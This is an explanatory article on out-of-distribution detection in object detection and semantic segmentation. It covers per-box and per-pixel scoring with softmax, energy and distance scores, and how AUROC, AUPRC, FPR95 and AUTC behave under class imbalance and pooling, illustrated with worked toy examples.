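# Out-of-distribution detection in object detection and semantic segmentation

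## Why a score for the whole image is not enough

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained model belongs to none of the classes the model learned. It is needed because an ordinary image classifier spreads its probability over a fixed list of classes. A classifier for cars, horses and people will label a photograph of a moose as one of those three. An OOD detection method separately judges whether the input belongs to any of the known classes. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID).

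Most of the research concerns classifiers, where one judgement covers the whole image. An object detector instead draws a box around each object and gives each box a class, while a semantic segmentation network gives a class to every pixel. In both tasks, a single image can contain both known and unknown things, which causes problems for methods built for classifiers.

### One input, one score, one threshold

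Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set the pattern for later work in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the field's name. Their method computes one score for the whole image and rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass, which requires no examples of unknown things. Four scores recur throughout the literature, and all are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a trained model without retraining it.

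Hendrycks and Gimpel's own baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces one raw number per class, the logit $f_i(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. MSP is the largest of them:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

This probability is misleading when taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class had a probability of 91%. The probability is more useful for ranking inputs. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was higher for a random ID test image than for a random picture from a dataset of scenes about 95% of the time.

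Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which uses the same logits differently (here with their temperature parameter set to 1):

$$E(x)=-\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

ID inputs tend to have low energy, so the usual score is $-E(x)$, which is high for familiar inputs. The argument for using energy starts from the identity $\log \mathrm{MSP}(x) = E(x) + \max_i f_i(x)$. For a familiar input, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two terms partly cancel and the softmax loses information that the logits held. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, replacing MSP with energy cut the average share of OOD images that pass at the 95% threshold from 51% to 33%, although MSP ranked the images better when the unknowns were texture photographs.

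The other two scores look at features, the vector $h(x)$ that the network computes just before its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian distribution to each class, with a mean $\mu_c$ per class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. Their score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, a distance that counts a deviation for less in directions where the training data already vary a lot:

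$$M(x)=\max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption on real features and found that it failed. They dropped it. Their method scales every feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance from the test image to its $k$-th nearest training image:

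$$S_k(x)=-\lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert$$

An invented example with three classes (car, horse, person) shows how the four differ. The classifier outputs logits of 10, 4 and 4 for a photograph of a car, and −1, 5 and −1 for a photograph of a moose. The features are two-dimensional, with class means at (6, 0) for car, (0, 6) for horse and (−6, 0) for person. Each class has four training photographs, which lie 2 units to either side of the mean and 1 unit above or below it, so the variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. The car photograph has features (5, 1) and the moose photograph has features (2, 3).

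| Score (higher means more ID) | Car photograph | Moose photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Negative energy | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Mahalanobis | −1.25 | −10 |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 2 | −0.07 | −0.31 |

MSP gives both photographs the same score because the highest logit leads the others by six in each, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Energy also depends on how high the logits are. The Mahalanobis value for the moose comes from its distance to the horse mean, 2²/4 + 3²/1 = 10, and its second-nearest training photograph is also a horse. Liu and colleagues give a similar real example, in which a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

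The toy numbers make the last three scores look better than they are. On real data, the ranking of the scores depends on which unknown images are used. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Sun and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score failed to flag 9% of house-number images and 84% of images from Places365, a dataset of scenes. The nearest-neighbour score failed to flag 28% and 48%, respectively.

### A street with cars and a moose

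*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) opens with an example in which a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD-100k makes an overconfident prediction for a moose on a road. Suppose there are also cars on the road. An image-level score gives one number for the whole picture. If the number is high, the system accepts everything in view, including the moose. If it is low, the system rejects the cars along with the moose, and the number doesn't show where the problem is. Whether the image as a whole is OOD has no good answer, because parts of it are ID and one part is OOD.

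Averaging scores over the whole image can also hide a small object. A moose 200 pixels wide and 200 high fills about 2% of a 1920 × 1080 frame. If ordinary pixels had a negative energy of 10 and moose pixels 5, the moose would lower the average only from 10 to 9.9, and the averages of two ordinary street scenes could easily differ by more than that. Using the lowest pixel score instead would detect the moose, but then a single odd pixel anywhere would be enough to flag the whole image.

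The natural remedy is to score each part of the image separately. The parts depend on the model, and they are quite different for detectors and segmentation networks.

### How a detector produces its boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the detector that much of this literature uses. The detector first turns the picture into a grid of features. At each grid position, a small sub-network takes nine reference boxes (three sizes, three shapes) and gives each one an "objectness" score and a correction to its position and size. A 1000 × 600 picture has roughly 20,000 reference boxes. Many of the resulting candidates overlap, so the detector removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression. When two candidates have an intersection over union (IoU, the area they share divided by the area they jointly cover) above 0.7, it keeps only the higher-scoring one. About 2,000 candidates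 remain.

The next stage, from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), pools the features inside each candidate box into a small grid of fixed size, computes a softmax over $K+1$ entries (the $K$ known classes plus a catch-all background class), and refines the box's coordinates. Duplicate removal then runs again, separately for each class, so a moose could in principle end up with one box labeled horse and another labeled cow.

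Finally, the detector discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual threshold as the one that maximises the detector's accuracy on the known classes. Unknown objects do not affect this choice, yet only the boxes that pass the threshold get an OOD score. This is especially awkward for MSP, because the threshold has already filtered the boxes on nearly the same quantity.

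A detector can fail on the moose in two ways. It may give the moose a box and a known class, such as "horse", which makes the moose a misclassified unknown. Or it may produce no box on the moose that clears the confidence threshold, which makes the moose an ignored unknown. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a giraffe that a detector labelled a horse with confidence 0.96. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) reports that detectors often misclassify unknown objects with very high confidence, even though their training is meant to make them reject everything outside the classes of interest.

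A good OOD score can flag the box around a misclassified unknown object, but an ignored object has no box to flag. Montoya and colleagues found that a detector produced no boxes at all for 59% of the images in one standard OOD test set. Lowering the confidence threshold would produce boxes for some ignored objects, but it would also add spurious boxes elsewhere.

Training makes ignored unknowns more likely. Annotators draw boxes only around objects of the known classes. When Ren and colleagues train the candidate stage, any reference box whose IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3 becomes a negative example. If a moose appears in the training images without an annotation, the reference boxes on it usually meet that condition, and the network learns to give them low objectness. Ren and colleagues define objectness as membership of a set of object classes as opposed to background, so despite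 its name it need not be high for objects in general.

The classification stage has a similar rule, but it covers different candidates. Girshick draws background examples from candidates whose best IoU with an annotated box lies between 0.1 and 0.5. An unannotated moose can therefore supply background examples if it is partly behind an annotated car, but not if it stands alone in a field. The background class gives a detector a category for inputs that fit none of the known classes, which a plain classifier lacks. But the detector assigns both empty road and unknown animals to this class and discards them.

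### How a segmentation network labels its pixels

For an image of $H \times W$ pixels, a segmentation network outputs $K$ logits at every pixel and labels the pixel with the class that has the largest logit. The network has labels only for its known classes, which *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025), a survey of OOD segmentation for driving, calls the closed-set assumption. A real street may contain pixels from other classes. Because the network has no candidate boxes and no step that discards regions, every pixel of the moose gets a known label. Depending on the list of classes, the flank might be labelled "horse" and the antlers "vegetation".

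All four scores can be computed for each pixel instead of the whole image. MSP and energy need only the $K$ logits at that pixel. The distance scores need a feature vector for each location, which the network's internal feature map supplies. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), for example, takes the feature at every location and averages its distances to the $k$ closest features from the training images. Thresholding the resulting map of scores gives a mask of suspected unknown regions.

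An unknown object therefore always receives scores, even when it is small or strange. However, its pixels may score well within the range of known classes, or only some of them may stand out.

### What changes when the parts get the scores

Scoring pixels or boxes separately requires more decisions per image, which creates more chances for false alarms. With one decision per image, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs raises a false alarm on one ID image in twenty. If the threshold instead accepts 95% of ID pixels, an ID image at 2048 × 1024, a common resolution for driving images, contains on average about 105,000 falsely flagged pixels. For boxes, if a street scene contains ten known objects and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of such scenes would have at least one, assuming the false alarms are independent.

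Lee and colleagues point out in their work on boxes that detections in one image depend on each other. The dependence is far stronger among pixels, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and the network computes their logits from overlapping patches of the picture. Errors therefore cluster. The 105,000 false pixels might form three large blobs on one road and nothing on the next, and those are very different situations for a car that has to decide whether to brake. Two million pixels from one picture also provide much less evidence about a method than two million independent tests would.

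Object edges also cause false alarms. A pixel on the outline of a car may have equally high logits for "car" and "road". Its MSP is then about 0.5, far below the 0.995 of the moose in the example above, although both candidate classes are known. In three driving scenes shown in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), maps of predictive entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the classes, responded strongly along ordinary scene edges and left holes and fragments inside the unknown objects. Three scenes are only an illustration, but some methods already correct for the effect. One that Zhao and colleagues describe suppresses scores near class boundaries and then smooths the map. It also standardises the largest logit separately for each predicted class, because some known classes tend to produce higher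 logits than others and a single threshold would treat them unequally.

For boxes, Lee and colleagues similarly observe that the scores of known objects change with the size of the box and with whether the image border cuts off the object. A car with half its body outside the frame is still a car, but its features differ from those of a complete one. In their simulated example, which has equal numbers of small and large boxes, known objects lie at an average distance of 10 from the training data when small and 0 when large. Unknown objects lie 2 units farther out at either size.

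When an unknown and a known box are the same size, the unknown one has the greater distance 92% of the time. When all the boxes are pooled, the figure drops to 71%. Half of the pooled pairs match in size and are ordered correctly 92% of the time. In another quarter, the unknown box is small and the known one large, and the order is practically always correct. In the last quarter, the sizes are reversed and the order is practically always wrong. The overall figure is therefore 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.25 = 0.71. A single threshold on the pooled boxes also finds none of the large unknown objects. The numbers are artificial, with a much bigger size effect than one would expect in practice, but the same mechanism applies whenever size shifts the scores.

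A box also rarely fits its object exactly, so it includes some road or sky, and the features inside it depend partly on the image outside it. The score for a moose on an ordinary street is therefore affected by the street.

### New classes and changed conditions

An object can be out of distribution in two ways. It may belong to a class the model does not have, such as a moose, or it may belong to a known class but appear under unfamiliar conditions, such as a car in heavy snow, at night or through a new camera. The second kind of change is called covariate shift. From here on, OOD refers only to new classes. This matches Sun and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, who both define unknowns by labels that do not overlap with the known ones.

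Early work used the term OOD more loosely. Hendrycks and Gimpel applied it to any test example from a different distribution than the training data. In one experiment, they trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and counted reviews of consumer products as OOD, even though product reviews can also be positive or negative.

The distinction matters because a driving system should flag the moose but still recognise the snow-covered car. None of the four scores has a built-in way to tell these cases apart. Snow can lower a car's logits and push its features away from the class mean, so the car can score like an object from an unknown class. A method that flags every car in the first snowfall might therefore do very well on a test of novelty but still be useless for driving.

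A score for the whole image can do well in evaluation without responding to unfamiliar objects. In the standard object detection benchmark, as Lee and colleagues note, the ID and OOD images come from different datasets, which differ in scenery and photographic style as well as in classes. If all the moose images came from one camera and all the car images from another, a score could separate them perfectly by responding only to differences between the cameras.

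## How AUROC, AUPRC and FPR at 95% TPR work for boxes and pixels

Most comparisons of OOD scores use three metrics: the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), and the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% (FPR95). Each requires only a score for every item and a label marking it as ID or OOD, so the formulas are the same for images, boxes and pixels. The results are harder to compare because box papers and pixel papers usually choose opposite groups as the positive class, and unknown objects cover only a tiny share of the pixels in most street scenes.

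### Ten scored items

Let $s(x)$ be a score that tends to be higher for positives, and suppose a system selects every item whose score is at least $t$. Three shares describe the outcome:

$$\mathrm{TPR}(t)=\frac{\text{selected positives}}{\text{all positives}},\qquad \mathrm{FPR}(t)=\frac{\text{selected negatives}}{\text{all negatives}},\qquad \mathrm{precision}(t)=\frac{\text{selected positives}}{\text{all selected items}}$$

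Another name for the TPR is recall. AUROC and AUPRC summarise what happens as the threshold moves through its whole range, while FPR95 describes a single point. With $n_+$ positives $x_1,\dots,x_{n_+}$, the definitions are:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\int \mathrm{TPR}\;d\,\mathrm{FPR}=P\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{AUPRC}=\int \mathrm{precision}\;d\,\mathrm{TPR}\approx\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\mathrm{precision}\big(s(x_i)\big)$$

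$$\mathrm{FPR95}=\min_t\{\mathrm{FPR}(t) : \mathrm{TPR}(t)\ge 0.95\}$$

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. In segmentation tables, AP often means AUPRC. This is different from the AP that measures how well a detector finds objects of its known classes.

Here is an invented list of ten objects, ordered by an OOD score that runs from 0 (familiar) to 1 (unfamiliar).

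| Rank | Object | OOD score | True group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moose | 0.95 | OOD |
| 2 | Car cut off by the image border | 0.80 | ID |
| 3 | Sofa on the road | 0.75 | OOD |
| 4 | Person | 0.50 | ID |
| 5 | Car | 0.45 | ID |
| 6 | Horse | 0.40 | ID |
| 7 | Second moose, seen from the side | 0.35 | OOD |
| 8 | Car | 0.20 | ID |
| 9 | Person | 0.10 | ID |
| 10 | Car | 0.05 | ID |

OOD is the positive class. The three unknown and seven known objects form 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, and AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the unknown object ranks higher. The first moose ranks above all seven known objects, the sofa above six and the second moose above three, so AUROC is 16/21, or 76%. Precision is 1/1 at the first moose, 2/3 at the sofa and 3/7 at the second moose, and AUPRC is the average of these, 70%. FPR95 requires finding at least 95% of the three unknown objects, which means all three.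 The threshold has to drop to 0.35, where the system also flags four of the seven known objects, so FPR95 is 57%.

If ID is the positive class instead, we read the list from the bottom. AUROC stays at 76% because the pairs are the same, but AUPRC rises to 90%. To reach 95% TPR, the system must accept all seven known objects, including the car at 0.80. It then also accepts the sofa and the second moose, which are two of the three unknown objects, so FPR95 is 67%.

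The AUPRC of 90% is less impressive than it looks. An uninformative score has an AUROC of about 50% whichever class is treated as positive, but its AUPRC is about equal to the share of positives, which here is 70% if ID is positive and 30% if OOD is.

### Which class counts as positive

Work on boxes follows a convention from image classification. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the FPR at 95% TPR as the probability that an OOD image passes as ID when 95% of ID images pass. The same paper reports AUPRC with ID as the positive class (AUPR-In) and with OOD as the positive class (AUPR-Out). Du and colleagues also treat ID as positive when they define FPR95 for boxes, and Lee and colleagues explicitly name ID as their positive class. In these papers, FPR95 is the share of unknown boxes that the system accepts as known.

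Pixel benchmarks usually do the reverse and treat anomalies as the positive class, as *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) does. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) defines FPR95 for pixels as the smallest share of ID pixels that a system must flag to find at least 95% of the OOD pixels. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) treats anomalies as positive for both pixels and whole photographs, so the convention isn't limited to pixel benchmarks.

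A lower FPR95 is better under either convention, but the two versions can differ greatly for the same scores. Suppose 90% of unknown objects score well outside the range of the known ones, and the other 10% are camouflaged, with scores that follow the same distribution as those of known objects. With ID as positive, a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects also accepts 95% of the camouflaged ones, which are 9.5% of all unknown objects, so FPR95 is 9.5%. With OOD as positive, the system must flag half of the camouflaged objects to reach 95%, which also flags half of the known objects, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC is 95% under both conventions.

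The difference can also go the other way. If 10% of the known items score like unknown ones, as pixels on object edges might, and the rest are easy to separate from the unknown items, FPR95 is 50% with ID as positive and 9.5% with OOD as positive. An FPR95 from a box paper therefore can't be compared with one from a pixel paper, even apart from the difference between boxes and pixels.

Setting a threshold that accepts 95% of known boxes requires only known boxes, but setting one that finds 95% of unknown pixels requires labelled unknown pixels. The pixel version measures how many false alarms come with a given level of recall, but it doesn't show how to set a threshold that reaches that recall on a new road.

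### A few unknown pixels among a million

If 10,000 of 1,000,000 pixels belong to unknown objects and a score has an FPR95 of 5% (OOD as positive), the threshold with 95% TPR flags 9,500 of the unknown pixels. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 ordinary pixels, which is 49,500. Only 16% of the 59,000 flagged pixels belong to unknown objects.

AUROC gives no hint of this. TPR and FPR are both shares within one group, so the relative size of the groups never enters. Precision does depend on it. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD pixels, then

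$$\mathrm{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

If the scores of unknown and ordinary pixels follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with the 5% FPR95 above has an AUROC of 99% and an AUPRC of about 77%. With ten times as many ordinary pixels of the same kind, AUROC stays at 99% and FPR95 at 5%, but precision at the same threshold falls from 16% to 2%, and AUPRC falls to about 51%.

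AUPRC still averages precision over thresholds, so 77% isn't the precision a user would see at any particular threshold. Without the extra pixels, precision is about 91% at the threshold that detects half of the unknown pixels and 16% at the one that detects 95% of them.

The share of pixels that belong to unknown objects varies widely between datasets. It is about 14% in RoadAnomaly21, a set of street photographs with animals and unusual vehicles, 1% in BDD-Anomaly, where motorcycles, trains and bicycles are the unknown objects, and 0.3% in RoadObstacle21, which shows objects lying on the road. These shares come from the pixel counts that Chan and colleagues publish, excluding the pixels that their evaluation ignores. At a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, precision on the three datasets would be 76%, 16% and 6%, respectively.

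This also means that AUPRC values from different datasets are not directly comparable. In Chan and colleagues' results, maximum softmax probability has an AUPRC of 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21, about twice the chance level for that dataset, and 15.7% on RoadObstacle21, about fifty times the chance level. With OOD as the positive class, its FPR95 is much better on RoadObstacle21, at 16.6% compared with 72.0% on RoadAnomaly21.

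Hendrycks and colleagues' best method on BDD-Anomaly, which uses the largest logit at each pixel, has a high AUROC of 92.6% and an FPR95 of 14.0% but an AUPRC of only 5.4%. They attribute the low AUPRC values of all their methods to class imbalance. Chan and colleagues make AUPRC their main pixel metric because it emphasises the rare class, and Shoeb and colleagues prefer it to AUROC for the same reason.

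However, *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that AUPRC is not always the better metric when classes are unbalanced, and that it can unduly favour improvements in subpopulations where positives are more common. The paper is about machine learning in general, but a similar effect for pixels could favour methods that improve on images with large unknown objects.

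Correcting one misordered pair always raises AUROC by the same amount, but its effect on AUPRC depends on where the pair sits in the ranking. Among the ten objects above, moving the sofa above the car at rank 2 corrects one of the 21 pairs, as does moving the second moose above the horse. Either change raises AUROC by 5 percentage points. AUPRC, with OOD as positive, rises by 11 points in the first case and 2 in the second, because one wrongly flagged object lowers precision more when the system has flagged only a few objects.

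The metrics can therefore rank methods differently. On StreetHazards, a simulated driving dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability with Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much the predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off. Softmax had the better AUROC, 87.7% against 69.9%, but dropout had the better AUPRC, 7.5% against 6.6%. This is some reason to use dropout in an early-warning system that acts only on its most suspicious pixels, though both AUPRC values are poor.

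When OOD is the positive class, FPR95 depends instead on the unknown pixels that are hardest to detect. On RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues report an AUPRC of 52.6% for a method that repaints the road and looks for differences, and 37.2% for one that resynthesises the whole image. But the repainting method has an FPR95 of 47.1%, compared with 4.7% for the other. The repainting method evidently ranks many obstacle pixels near the top but ranks more than 5% of them below many ordinary road pixels.

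Shoeb and colleagues' results on LostAndFound, a set of street images with small road hazards, include an extreme case. The method listed as LR has the second-highest AUPRC, 83.7%, but an FPR95 of 100%, which means that reaching 95% recall would require flagging every ordinary pixel. That could happen if the method gives the lowest possible score to more than 5% of the unknown pixels, for example because it skips some regions entirely. An FPR95 of 100% doesn't make the method useless, since it also has the best component-level result on that dataset.

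### A box example with real counts

Lee and colleagues report enough detail to convert the percentages for boxes into counts of detections. Their detector for BDD100K produces 206,339 ID detections on the validation images and 2,382 OOD detections on images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The energy score has an FPR95 of 60.03%, with ID as the positive class.

At the threshold that accepts 95% of known boxes, the system rejects the other 5%, or about 10,317 boxes. It accepts 60.03% of unknown boxes and rejects the other 39.97%, or about 952. Only 8% of the boxes it rejects are unknown.

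These ratios reflect the sizes of the datasets, not how often unknown objects appear on roads. For example, the detector for PASCAL-VOC, a dataset of ordinary photographs with 20 classes, produces 17,155 ID and 1,216 OOD detections, again with unknowns from MS-COCO. The energy score has a similar FPR95 of 57.40%, but the system now catches about 518 unknown boxes and rejects 858 known ones, so 38% of its rejections are correct. On a road with one unknown box for every 10,000 known boxes, the BDD100K error rates would mean about 1,250 wrong rejections for every correct one.

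This benchmark labels every evaluated detection as ID or OOD according to the image it comes from. A spurious box on a patch of wall in an OOD photograph therefore counts as an unknown object. The calculation also leaves out unknown objects that the detector ignores, so catching 952 boxes doesn't mean catching 40% of the unknown objects.

Lee and colleagues interpret both box metrics by giving each unknown box a rank, which is the share of known boxes that look no more familiar than it does. AUROC is one minus the average rank, and FPR95 is the share of unknown boxes with a rank above 5%. On BDD100K, the energy score's AUROC of 77.47% means that, on average, an unknown box looks more familiar than about 23% of known boxes. Its FPR95 of 60% means that the other 40% of unknown boxes look less familiar than at least 95% of known boxes.

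Because AUROC measures average rank, two scores can have nearly the same AUROC but differ greatly near the threshold. On PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 83.20% and energy has 83.55%. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of known boxes, softmax detects about 340 of the 1,216 unknown boxes and energy detects 518.

Neither Du and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report AUPRC in their main tables. It would be nearly useless on BDD100K with ID as the positive class, because a random score would reach about 99%. Treating OOD as positive would lower chance to about 1%, and the result would depend heavily on how many OOD photographs the benchmark includes.

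### Pooling pixels or averaging images

Each metric can be computed once over all the pixels in a test set or separately for each image. *AUPIMO* (2024), a paper on benchmarks for visual anomaly detection, distinguishes error rates over all the pixels of a dataset, over the pixels of one image, and over one anomalous region. Shoeb and colleagues pool all test pixels, which they say reduces the influence of variation between images. Hendrycks and colleagues compute the metrics for each image and average the results, because all the pixels together would not fit in memory.

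Averaging AUROC over images can give a very different result from computing it on pooled pixels. Suppose two images of the same size each contain equal numbers of ordinary and unknown pixels. In a sunny scene, ordinary pixels have an OOD score of 1 and unknown pixels a score of 3. In a night scene, where everything looks less familiar, the scores are 5 and 7. Each image has perfect separation, so the average AUROC is 100%. When the pixels are pooled, the unknown pixels of the sunny scene score below the ordinary pixels of the night scene. This puts a quarter of all ordinary-unknown pairs in the wrong order, so AUROC falls to 75%.

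The pooled number is closer to what a system with one fixed threshold would achieve. A threshold of 2 works in the sunny scene but flags every pixel in the night scene, while a threshold of 6 works at night but misses every unknown pixel in the sunny scene. Averaging over images lets the threshold adapt to each image using that image's labels. A deployed system could try to adapt to the lighting, but it wouldn't have those labels.

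Limited memory is not a good reason to avoid pooling pixels across images. *Image Segmentation Using Text and Image Prompts* (2021) describes a way to approximate the pooled curve with only one image in memory at a time. The method fixes a set of thresholds, counts the correct and incorrect pixels at each threshold in every image, and adds up the counts.

Pooling, however, lets large objects dominate the score. Suppose a test set has five images of equal size. In one, an unknown truck covers 40% of the image, and in each of the others an unknown object covers 0.5%. A system that finds the whole truck and misses the other four objects has a pooled TPR of 40/42, or 95%, but the average of the five recalls is 20%. These object sizes are within the range that Chan and colleagues report for anomalies in RoadAnomaly21, which cover from 0.5% to 40% of the image.

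*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes a compromise that avoids both problems. At each threshold, the evaluator computes precision and recall for every image, averages each across images, and draws the curve from these averages. All images then share the same thresholds and have equal weight. This method still needs a rule for images without unknown objects, where recall is undefined, and a small object can still have little effect on the score when a larger one is in the same image. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) keeps AUPRC and FPR95 for its pixel benchmark but notes that they fail to evaluate small anomalies properly, and adds metrics that count connected regions.

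### Is there one threshold that works?

AUROC and AUPRC cover every threshold, but a deployed system uses a single threshold that somebody has to choose in advance. Suppose all known items score between 0.49 and 0.50 and all unknown items between 0.51 and 0.52. AUROC and AUPRC are both 100% and FPR95 is 0%. But if a change of weather raises every score by 0.02, a threshold of 0.505 will flag every known item. Another detector that scores known items near 0.1 and unknown items near 0.9 would have the same perfect results, but the shift would hardly affect its decisions.

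*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) makes this criticism of the standard metrics and proposes the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). The method takes OOD as positive, uses scores between 0 and 1, and plots two error rates against the threshold: the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of unknown items below the threshold. AUTC is the average of the areas under these two curves, and lower is better:

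$$\mathrm{AUTC}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \mathrm{FPR}(t)\,dt+\int_0^1 \mathrm{FNR}(t)\,dt\right)$$

The formula simplifies. The area under the FPR curve equals the mean score of the known items, $m_{\mathrm{ID}}$, and the area under the FNR curve equals one minus the mean score of the unknown items, $m_{\mathrm{OOD}}$. So

$$\mathrm{AUTC}=\frac{1-(m_{\mathrm{OOD}}-m_{\mathrm{ID}})}{2}$$

AUTC is 0 if all known items score 0 and all unknown items score 1, and 0.5 if the two groups have the same mean score. It is 0.49 in the example with the narrow gap and about 0.1 for the detector with scores near 0.1 and 0.9. For the ten objects, the mean score is 0.357 for known objects and 0.683 for unknown ones, so AUTC is 0.34. In the paper's comparison, the model with the worst AUTC had an AUROC above 95%.

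Because the simplified formula uses only the two means, rescaling the scores changes AUTC even if every possible decision stays the same. In the ten-object list, moving all scores above 0.6 to almost 1 and all others to almost 0, while keeping their order, improves AUTC from 0.34 to 0.24, although thresholds can still select exactly the same sets of objects. Energy scores have no natural range, so they need rescaling before AUTC can be computed. If the rescaling uses the lowest and highest scores in the test set, one extreme pixel among millions can squeeze all the other scores together and push AUTC toward 0.5.

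The standard metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use them to compare methods that output probabilities, energies or distances. AUROC also stays the same when the proportion of unknown items changes, which is useful when nobody knows how common unknown objects will be. FPR at 95% TPR, with in-distribution items as positives, corresponds to a threshold that a developer could set before deployment.

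AUTC can still be useful as an additional metric. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which concerns arc welding, discusses it alongside AUROC and FPR95 and calls the 95% threshold arbitrary. For a system that will run at a fixed threshold, a more direct test is to set that threshold on ID validation data, keep it unchanged, and report the false alarms and missed unknowns on test images from several kinds of weather and several cameras. Unlike AUTC, this test doesn't depend on the units of the score, and it would expose the narrow gap in the example when the weather changed.

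## Image-level scores applied pixel by pixel

A classifier's OOD score is easy to compute at every pixel, but a score that works on whole images may not work on individual pixels. *Fishyscapes* (2019), a benchmark for unexpected objects in driving scenes, noted that nobody had assessed how well methods built for image classification generalise to pixels. The first studies to do so, between 2019 and 2021, found that the scores did much worse than on whole images and that many of their false alarms fell on the outlines of ordinary objects.

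### Adapting seven methods

Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, compared seven methods. Four had done well on image classification and were practical to run on large images: maximum softmax, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and a learned confidence score. The other three were existing measures of uncertainty. They left out ensembles of networks, which would have needed too much GPU memory.

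| Method | Score at each pixel | Change to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Largest class probability | None |
| ODIN | Largest class probability after dividing the logits by a temperature T | None |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the pixel's features to the nearest class mean | Extra layer that reduces 512 features to 32 |
| Confidence | Output of a branch that estimates how reliable the prediction is | Extra output branch |
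| Entropy | How evenly the probability spreads over the classes | None |
| Sum of variances | Variance of the class probabilities over several runs with dropout, added over classes | Dropout layers |
| Mutual information | Entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the runs | Dropout layers |

ODIN comes from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. At a high temperature, its score for $K$ classes is approximately

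$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{f_{\max}-\bar f}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average logit, so it ranks pixels by how far the largest logit exceeds the average. The original method also shifts the input slightly in a direction that raises the confidence. Angus and colleagues removed this step from every method that had one, because choosing the size of the shift requires OOD examples. However, they still chose ODIN's temperature with OOD examples, which gave it an advantage over the others.

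The Mahalanobis score used a separate mean for each class at every position in the image, and one covariance matrix per class. This takes a lot of memory. With 19 classes and a feature map of 128 × 256 positions, for example, the means alone would need about 319 million numbers at 512 features per position, or 20 million at 32. Even with the extra layer, the method was too large for one of the two networks.

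The confidence branch outputs a number $c$ between 0 and 1 at each pixel. During training, for a random half of the pixels, the procedure replaces the prediction with a mixture of the prediction (weight $c$) and the correct answer (weight $1-c$). A low $c$ therefore reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction, but the loss also contains a term $-0.5\log c$ that makes low confidence costly. If the network gives the correct class a probability $p$, the expected loss is lowest at

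$$c=\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{2(1-p)}\right)$$

Confidence should fall below 1 only where the network gives the correct class a probability below one half. So the branch learns to recognise the network's mistakes on known classes, which may not resemble unknown objects.

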